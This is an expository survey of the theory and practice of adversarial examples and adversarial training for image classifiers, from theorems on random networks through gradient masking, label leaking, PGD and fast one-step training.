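With odd nonlinearities, this argument needs no limit on width or depth, and only the first layer has to be convolutional and random. Daniely also proves a version for rectifier networks of constant depth. Neither version shows how to find the adversarial example. The guaranteed distance shrinks with the number of channels instead of the total number of features, so the theorems are uninformative for an ordinary colour photograph, which has three channels.

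*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proves that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 0.95. For inputs whose features are mostly not close to zero, the step is of order ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of features. This is essentially the shortest possible, because a much shorter perturbation typically can't flip the sign of even a random linear function.

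The proof again shows that the output is bounded, that the gradient isn't small and that it changes little nearby. Daniely and Mehalel deal with the repeated weights by splitting the signals into frequencies. A convolutional layer acts on each frequency separately, so one large matrix with repeated entries becomes many small random matrices that standard methods can handle.

The depth must be constant, and the number of channels can at most roughly double from one layer to the next. The nonlinearity must be smooth, which excludes the rectifier but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the theorem also holds for rectifiers. Every layer, including the input, must have enough channels relative to the number of positions. The constants in the proof require more than a thousand channels, so the theorem again does not cover colour photographs, which have three.

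| Theorem | Networks | Attack | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, rectifiers | Many small steps | Each layer much narrower than the last |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, rectifiers or smooth units | One step | Width below an exponential limit, and above d for rectifiers |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Many layers, rectifiers | One step | Constant depth, no exponential gaps in width |
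| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any nonlinearity | One step | Widths that grow with d, at any rate |
| Daniely | Convolutional, rectifiers or odd units | None given | Many channels, and constant depth for rectifiers |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units | One step | Constant depth, limited growth in width, many channels |

### Training that stays close to the start

None of these theorems applies directly to a trained network. A random network's output is small because its weights are independent of the input, and training makes the weights depend on the data. If the gradient lined up with the input, the output in the 10,000-feature example could reach 71 instead of 0.71, and the distance to the boundary would be 100 instead of 1. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

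A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight changes only negligibly from its random initial value. Theorists call this lazy training and have studied it extensively because they can prove that it learns. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that one gradient step on the input still flips the sign of the output of a two-layer rectifier network trained this way.

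They start with weight vectors of length about √d and assume that none of them moves by more than C/√m, where m is the number of hidden units and C is a constant. The output is again scaled by 1/√m, so for an input of length 1, moving one vector changes the output by at most C/m, and moving all m changes it by at most C. The output stays of order 1 and the gradient's length stays of order √d, so a step of about 1/√d is enough. This is again 1% of the input's length when d is 10,000.

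Wang and colleagues show that, for any distribution of inputs of length 1, with high probability every network whose weights stay within the permitted distance has an error of at least 90% under attack. Because this holds for all such networks at once, the training algorithm makes no difference, and even adversarial training can't produce a robust network unless it moves the weights further. The theorem requires the width to be at least d^2.4 and, as with random networks, below an exponential limit.

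In the experiments, robust accuracy rose when the weights could move further from their starting values. Networks trained in the ordinary way may therefore be more robust than the theorem implies.

### Training that prefers fragile networks

Two further results drop the assumption that the weights stay near their starting values. They concern two-layer rectifier networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions settle to those of a solution to a margin problem, or at least of a point that satisfies its first-order conditions. The margin problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

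For a linear classifier, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example in Euclidean distance. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that solving it for a network with a hidden layer can instead put the boundary close to the training examples.

Their simplest example has d training inputs. Input i has the value √d in feature i and zero elsewhere, and half the inputs belong to each class. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per input, with an output weight of +1 or −1 depending on that input's class, and both give every input a score of exactly +1 or −1.

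- In the robust network, unit i outputs max(0, 2xᵢ/√d − 1). The bias keeps it firmly off for all the other inputs.
- In the fragile network, unit i outputs max(0, xᵢ/√d). It has smaller weights and no bias, so the margin problem favours it, but the other inputs leave it exactly at the point of switching on.

With d = 10,000, no perturbation shorter than 50 changes a label in the robust network. In the fragile network, a perturbation of length 2.8 can change one. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 features that belong to the other class, which switches on 5,000 units. Each unit contributes 0.0004, and together they move the score from 1 to −1.

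A single gradient-sign step can fail to reveal this weakness. Software usually sets a rectifier's slope to zero at its kink, so the gradient at a training input comes only from that input's own unit, and the step changes just one feature. After a tiny random shift to the input, about half the other units are active, and a step of slightly more than 0.04 per feature flips the label.

Vardi and colleagues prove that training generally produces fragile networks when the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. There is a robust network that only perturbations with length of order √d can fool, but gradient flow reaches one that much shorter perturbations can fool. For m training inputs with a constant share in each class, a length of order √(d/m) is enough. The result holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training fits the data. The same perturbation,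 up to sign, works for every training input. It depends only on the training data, so it also transfers between networks.

The proof covers only small training sets, with about √d examples if the inputs are random. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested sets of up to d^1.5 examples, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the smallest in the set, and one short perturbation flipped all of these. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much further than anyone trains in practice, because gradient flow reaches the margin solution only in the limit.

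In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to test data and to much larger training sets. Their inputs form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They prove that gradient flow finds a network that classifies new inputs accurately but can be fooled by a perturbation of order √(d/k). Here too, there exists a network that withstands perturbations of order √d.

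Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. For 100 very tight clusters with exactly perpendicular centres in 10,000 dimensions, the linear classifier gives each centre a score of +1 or −1. Its gradient has length 0.1, so the boundary is 10 from each centre. A rectifier network with one unit per cluster can keep the boundary at least 50 from each centre, because near each centre it responds to only one direction. They prove that the trained networks, although nonlinear, remain sensitive to all k cluster directions, like the linear classifier.

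## Linear classifiers trained against their own worst case

Gradient flow can converge to a fragile network even when a robust one exists, because the ordinary loss does not measure performance under attack. Adversarial training replaces each training input with a perturbed one that raises the current model's loss. For a deep network, finding the perturbation requires a search at every training step, and the search can miss the worst one. For logistic regression, the gradient-sign step is exactly the worst perturbation, so the loss can include its effect directly.

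### The attack inside the loss

The worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b), the score counted as positive on the correct side, by ε‖w‖₁. In terms of the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large, the worst-case loss is

adversarial loss = softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Training minimises the average of this formula over the examples. The formula is convex in the weights and the bias, so training has no poor local minima.

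Goodfellow and colleagues print the loss differently, as softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), so y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁. The two versions agree for a 3, where y = +1. For a 7, the sign of ε‖w‖₁ flips, and the printed formula describes a perturbation that makes the digit easier to classify. In the 784-pixel classifier with weights of ±0.05, a perturbation with ε = 0.25 shifts scores by 9.8. A 7 with a score of −4 has a loss of 0.02 before the attack and 5.8 after the worst one, but the printed formula gives one millionth.

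In the misprinted formula, ε‖w‖₁ always appears next to b, so a model can cancel it by raising b by the same amount. Minimising this formula gives the same weights as ordinary logistic regression, with a bias that favours 3s. The analysis in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* correctly multiplies only the score by the label.

### How it differs from an L1 penalty

L1 regularisation also discourages a large ‖w‖₁, by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss with a fixed λ. Adversarial training puts the norm inside the softplus, so its effect depends on the example. If ‖w‖₁ rises by a small amount while the margin stays the same, the L1 penalty rises by λ times that amount, and the adversarial loss rises by ε times that amount multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the wrong digit after the attack.

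| Margin after the worst attack | Probability of the wrong digit | Pressure on the norm, adversarial (ε = 0.25) | Pressure on the norm, L1 penalty (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 0.246 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.0045 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.00008 | 0.25 |

In adversarial training, an example stops shrinking the weights once it is classified correctly by a wide margin, but the L1 penalty keeps shrinking them regardless. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the L1 penalty more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that a model too simple to fit its data never reaches large margins, so adversarial training keeps shrinking its weights and makes the underfitting worse.

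"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the L1 penalty should be even harsher on deep networks, because it treats every hidden unit as if an attacker could push it to its own worst case. Maxout networks on MNIST had trained well on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. When an L1 penalty on the first layer was used instead, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, was already too large, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but had no regularisation benefit.

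This is a weak control because a penalty on the first layer alone doesn't limit how far an attack can move the scores. A maxout network can shrink its first-layer weights and enlarge the next layer's without changing its output. The penalty coefficient and the attack budget are also in different units.

The fading has another consequence when some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack. The weights then keep growing and only their proportions settle, as in training by gradient flow. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that, under gradient descent with any constant step size, the weights converge in direction to the weights of Euclidean length 1 with the largest worst-case margin. Earlier work required step sizes exponentially small in the number of features.

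One of its examples has two training inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both positive, and a perturbation budget of 0.25. Ordinary training would tend towards weights in a 2 to 1 ratio. Adversarial training tends to put all the weight on the first feature, because the attacker can reduce the first input's second feature to zero. It converges very slowly, at the rate ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which is still 0.19 after a million steps.

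### Trading accuracy for robustness

Dropping a useful feature lowers accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised a model in which the drop is easy to compute. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The others are only weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 900 of them, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label.

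The sign of each weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of the weak features has the same mean, 0.1 times the label, but a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.2 shifts that mean to −0.1 times the label, and the sign of the average then matches the label 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so the same attack does not change its sign.

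| Budget | Accuracy from averaging the 900 weak features | Accuracy from the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 95% |

Using all the features together doesn't protect against the attack. The most accurate classifier possible on clean data, which weights each feature by the evidence it provides, is right 99.95% of the time without an attack and 0.4% of the time under an attack with a budget of 0.2.

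Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every classifier. At a budget of 0.2, the attacker can give the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked example whose strong feature is right then looks like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to give both the same label. The first kind is 19 times as common as the second, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

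The closed-form loss gives the result of adversarial training on this problem, assuming unlimited data. A weak feature with a small positive weight v adds 0.1v to the average margin, and an attack with budget ε subtracts εv. When ε is above 0.1, the attack subtracts more than the feature adds, so the feature's best weight is exactly zero. The strong feature adds 0.9 times its weight on average, so its weight stays positive up to a budget of 0.9. For budgets between 0.1 and 0.9, adversarial logistic regression therefore uses only the strong feature and has an accuracy of 95%, with or without the attack.

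Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear support vector machine. With 900 features, their result requires the weak features to have a mean of at least 0.133. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training keeps 95% accuracy at every attack budget below 1. They fix the length of the weight vector, which prevents training from setting all the weights to zero.

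They also looked for the pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone produced a robust classifier, and adding pixels less related to the label raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

The model uses data on which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Real tasks may differ, since people seem to be both on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Whether photographs have the same trade-off as the model's data is an empirical question.

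### Predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they largely do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of every input. In the 900-feature model, a budget of 0.2 lowers this average from 0.9 to 0.7 for the strong feature and from about 0.1 to −0.1 for a weak one, so the weak features are useful but non-robust.

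On this account, a classifier trained only for accuracy learns every useful feature, including brittle ones that an adversarial perturbation flips. Separately trained networks make the same mistakes because they learn the same brittle features from similar data.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything predictive. They chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

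| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the harder test because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible features will call dogs cats. It can only do well on real images by relying on the perturbations instead.

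In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the brittle features. They started from unrelated images and adjusted them until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original training images. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

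Ilyas and colleagues report three objections from other researchers. One is from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that can't be used to train a network to classify real images, so brittle features aren't the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that useful brittle features are enough to keep ordinary classifiers vulnerable. They also say the result supports their account of transfer, because the examples without useful features were the ones that failed to transfer.

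Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also change the robust features slightly, which would let a network learn from those. Goh measured this leakage for the randomly chosen classes and found that it could explain a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is unlikely to explain the last row, where the robust features favour the wrong class. Goh also objected that a useful non-robust feature might just be a useful robust one mixed with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this, but argue that a network trained on such features wouldn't have worked on real images.

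The experiments are good evidence that perturbations carry predictive information. They don't rule out the linear explanation, because softmax regression should pass the same test. Pushing an image towards a class adds a pattern aligned with that class's weights, and a second linear model trained on the altered images would learn similar weights. The 900-feature model combines the two accounts, since the data contain many weak features and the linear score adds up their small changes. Gorton and Lewis, who titled their paper as a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, look for the cause in how a network stores its features.

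People may be able to see the brittle features, at least partly. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images, and they did well above chance for most of the images.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to a simple Gaussian classifier under Euclidean attacks. It learns the mean and variance of each class and derives its weights from them. Adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces each variance v with

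v/2 + a + √(av + v²/4)

where a grows with the budget. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. Ordinary training weights the two features 1 to 10, the same tilted boundary as in Tanay and Griffin's example. With a = 0.1 the proportion becomes 1 to 0.87. The boundary moves from 0.20 to 0.82 away from each class mean, and clean accuracy drops from 92% to 86%.

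### Exact error rates with many features

These examples assume unlimited data. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives the error rates for limited data, in the limit where the numbers of training examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. The inputs are Gaussian, and a hidden linear rule assigns the labels, with or without noise. In this limit, the errors no longer depend on the particular training set, and a small set of equations determines them. Simulations with 1,000 features already agreed well with the theory.

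The error under attack has two parts, the clean error and the boundary error. With noiseless labels, the clean error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° gives a 10% error rate. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack but that the attacker can cause it to misclassify. Turning the learned weights towards the true weights reduces the clean error but can increase the boundary error.

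If all the features are of one kind, adversarial training makes no difference once data are plentiful. For any training budget, the difference in error shrinks at least as fast as the ratio of features to examples. Adversarial training helps only when some features are more robust than others, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Protecting the brittle features then raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error, and for small enough budgets their sum falls. Protecting all the features equally also worked well, because it hardly affects the robust ones.

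When the attacker mostly perturbs directions that don't affect the true rule's output, training with a large enough perturbation budget removes the boundary error without raising the clean error. The trade-off between the two errors comes from directions that do affect the output.

Tanner and colleagues measure the attacker's budget in a weighted Euclidean norm. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, extended the theory to the max norm and asked which weight penalty to add to adversarial training. With few examples and a large budget, an L1 penalty gives a lower error under attack than a squared Euclidean one. As the budget grows from zero, the best exponent on the weights in the penalty moves smoothly from 2 to 1, so neither standard penalty is best at intermediate budgets. This fits the closed-form loss, in which the L1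 norm of the weights determines the damage. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives similar equations for data whose observed features depend on a smaller set of hidden variables.

### Sparse weights and the choice of budget

Adversarial training under the max norm tends to set many weights to exactly zero, and statisticians value this for its own sake. Their standard tool is the Lasso, a linear regression that predicts a number and adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. The gradient-sign step is exact for squared error too, as Haldar and Song point out. If r is the prediction error on an example, the worst-case loss is

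(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with the Lasso on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. The two methods produced almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of each was varied.

The middle term explains an advantage of adversarial training over the Lasso. It multiplies the L1 norm by the size of the error, so noisier data get a stronger penalty. Setting the Lasso's penalty with a theoretical guarantee requires knowing how noisy the data are, but Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the adversarial budget can be set without knowing this.

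They also describe the two extremes. All the weights are zero once the budget reaches

(largest |x₁ⱼy₁ + … + xₙⱼyₙ| over the features j) / (|y₁| + … + |yₙ|)

With labels of ±1 and plenty of data, this threshold is 0.9 in the 900-feature model, the same as for logistic regression. Multiplying all the y values by ten does not change it. If there are more features than examples, every budget below a second, lower threshold gives the same weights, those with the smallest L1 norm that fit the training data perfectly.

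The upper threshold gives a default budget, which should be just large enough to make all the weights zero when the outputs are pure noise. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) used this default to predict a trait of wheat from the genomes of 504 lines. The model explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a Lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Their method took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver hadn't finished after a day.

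Training with gradient-sign steps also works here, but slowly, because the L1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* shows that weights on features smaller than the budget jump back and forth across zero, and that for any number of steps T there is a dataset on which the loss is still high after T steps, whatever the step size. The construction needs 16T⁴ + 1 features, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps, so the result matters more for guarantees than for practice. For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kink by treating the norm as a separate variable. For regression problems such as the wheat one, they solve a series of ridge regressions, which penalise squared weights and so have no kink.

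In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) place adversarial regression in a larger family of methods. At one end is ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker can change every training example by the same amount. At the other end, the attacker can change some examples less in order to change others more, which gives the square-root Lasso, an older method designed to work without knowing the noise level. They prove that every method in the family works without this knowledge. With n examples, the prediction error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and as fast as 1/n if few features matter and the data meet some further conditions.

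Training against Euclidean attacks doesn't produce sparse weights. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that under these attacks adversarial least squares behaves like ordinary least squares with a squared penalty on the weights. The strength of the penalty changes during training, depending on the size of the weights relative to the prediction error.

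The wheat experiment measured prediction on ordinary data, and a budget chosen for prediction need not match the one an attacker will use. Sparse weights also don't guarantee robustness. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* found that classifiers on sparse combinations of pixels withstood max-norm attacks that made dense ones fail. But it notes that sparsity helps only for a given margin, and removing a feature can shrink the margin as well as the L1 norm.

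### Can a linear model resist?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought it misguided to single out deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial examples. They argued that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists perturbation, whereas a linear model can't be constant near its training points and still give different points different outputs.

The statement about constancy is true, since a linear score has the same slope everywhere. But a classifier resists an attack as long as its label stays the same, which requires the margin to exceed ε‖w‖₁. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that uses only the strong feature meets this condition at every budget below 1 on all the examples it classifies correctly. The SVM on Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images also meets it, until the attack turns the images grey.

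A narrower version of the claim does hold. A linear classifier can get every training image right only up to a budget of half the max-norm distance between the two classes' convex hulls, where a class's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its images. An unrestricted classifier can go up to half the max-norm distance between the two closest images from different classes, which is never less and can be much more. For example, if a single feature takes the values −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other, the linear limit is zero and the general limit is 0.5. For purely black-and-white digits, any two different images differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so the general limit on the training set is also 0.5, twice the budget that Goodfellow and colleagues used. The linear limit is lower if some weighted average of 3s is closer to a weighted average of 7s than any single 3 is to any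 single 7.

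## Deep networks trained on one-step perturbations

Deep networks have no formula for the worst-case loss like the one for linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained maxout networks on the average of two losses, one for the clean digit and one for the same digit after a gradient-sign step:

training loss = ½ loss(x) + ½ loss(x + ε·sign(input gradient))

They recomputed the step throughout training, so the altered digits always targeted the network's current weights.

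### The maxout network of 2014

Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then widened each hidden layer from 240 to 1,600 units and used the error on altered validation digits to decide when to stop training. The wider network's clean test error averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it, when the network overfitted slightly.

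The error rate on digits altered by a gradient-sign step fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Two control experiments replaced the gradient-sign step in training with random noise of the same maximum size. A network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. The protection therefore came from the direction of the training perturbations. This fits the linear explanation, since random noise barely changes a linear score.

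The 17.9% error rate comes from the same attack that the network was trained on. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 82.1%, and a stronger attack could reveal that it is much lower.

### A loss curve with a misleading slope

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point the step reaches. It can do this by lowering the loss throughout the permitted region, which makes the network robust, or by changing the slope of the loss at the image so that the step leads to a point where the loss is low.

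In this example, only one pixel of the image affects the loss, and it can change by at most 8 brightness levels. There are two classes, so the predicted label is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. The table gives the loss at five values of the pixel, and the loss is linear between them.

| Change in the pixel | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before adversarial training | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.62 |
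| Loss after adversarial training | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.62 |

Before training, the loss at the image rises as the pixel gets brighter, so the gradient-sign step brightens the pixel by 8 levels and the loss reaches 1.62. Training swaps the two values next to the image and changes nothing else important. The loss at the image now rises as the pixel gets darker, so the step darkens the pixel, but the loss drops to 0.03, lower than on the unaltered image. The training loss falls from 0.97 to 0.17. However, the highest loss within the permitted range is still 1.62, and brightening the pixel by more than about 3.3 levels still changes the label.

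This is a form of gradient masking in which the gradient is as large as before but points in the wrong direction. A saturated sigmoid instead masks the gradient by making it almost zero.

Gradient descent doesn't directly optimize for such a curve. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight updates don't account for how the attack will change in response. But once training has produced such a curve, the loss is low at the two points where training measures it, and nothing reverses the change.

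### The iterated attack

An attacker can get past the dent by measuring the slope in more than one place. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used an attack that repeats the gradient-sign step with a small step size, starting from the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point instead:

1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every feature.
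2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every feature to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is time, restart from other random points and keep the most harmful result.

Suppose α is 2 levels and the random start on the example curve is +2, where the loss is 0.44. The slope there is positive, so the attack moves to +4, where the loss is 0.83 and the label is already wrong. It continues to +6 and then to +8, where the loss is 1.62.

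If the attack starts at the image, it moves to −2, where the slope sends it back to the right, and then alternates between −2 and 0 forever. It succeeds only from starting points above +1, which make up 44% of the permitted range. The probability that ten random starts all fail is 0.3%.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial ones. They varied the maximum change to each pixel at random, up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained with a single maximum resisted only perturbations of that size.

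When Kurakin and colleagues used the gradient-sign step for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly and 88.7% of photographs altered by up to 8 levels. The attack therefore corrected the network's answer on at least 12% of the photographs. They called this label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the step, which is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps. The 2014 maxout network also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test digits at a budget of 0.3, too few to notice among its errors.

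To avoid the problem, they trained another network on examples perturbed by a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. At a budget of 16 levels, its accuracy after one such step was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under the iterated version of the same attack, the accuracies were 1.5% and 0.7%, so training on single steps gave almost no protection against it. They also tried training on iterated attacks, but this didn't help, and they suggested that it might need much larger networks.

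### Gradient masking on ImageNet

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues examined the network trained on least-likely-class steps. They pointed out that one-step training has two very different kinds of solution. In one, no permitted perturbation raises the loss much. In the other, the linear approximation fits the loss so badly that the one-step attack produces only weak perturbations.

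Their measurements showed that the network had moved towards the second kind. One step reached 19% of the loss from an iterated attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterated perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had a larger norm in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one, so the loss had not simply become flat.

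The table gives the error rates of the two networks under four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

As expected, perturbing the ordinary network along its own gradient does more harm than using another network's gradient, and two gradient steps do more harm than a random step followed by one gradient step. Both results are reversed for the adversarially trained network. The example curve shows how a random first step can help the attack. Two gradient steps of 4 levels lead from 0 to −4 and back to 0, but a random first step has an even chance of reaching +4, from where a gradient step leads to +8.

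The 2014 maxout network had already shown a hint of this. Its error rate was 19.6% on digits altered with an undefended network's gradient and 17.9% on digits altered with its own.

Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against networks that had not been adversarially trained. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack produce weaker perturbations, rather than only teaching the network to recognise them, as in label leaking.

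To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't affect. This lowered the highest error rate among 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. Attackers with access to the weights could still fool the network about as often as before, either with an iterated attack or with a random first step.

### Training on iterated attacks

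A more expensive remedy is to use a stronger attack during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the examples it produces. If the inner maximum is small, the loss stays small under every permitted perturbation. One-step training replaces this maximum with the loss at a single perturbed point. Mądry and colleagues used PGD with random starts, which also only approximates the maximum.

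To test how well PGD maximizes the loss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss. The similar losses are good evidence for this, but they can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks don't reach.

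Networks trained on single gradient-sign steps with large perturbation budgets overfitted to the one-step attack and had no robustness against PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that one step found nearly the same perturbations as PGD, so one-step training was reasonable.

The next table gives the accuracy of the networks that they trained with PGD.

| Test | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
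|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as used in training (40 and 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| One step computed on a separately trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |

More steps cause more errors on both networks, and a step computed on a copy causes fewer errors than one computed on the network itself. So neither network shows the symptoms that Tramèr and colleagues found. The one-step result on CIFAR-10 still understates the error rate by ten percentage points.

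The MNIST result may be weak evidence about harder tasks. Tramèr and colleagues note that turning every pixel fully black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. Network size also mattered, since small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label.

### Random starts revive the single step

Training with a PGD attack of N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single step but computed the gradient at a random point within the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts.

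| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

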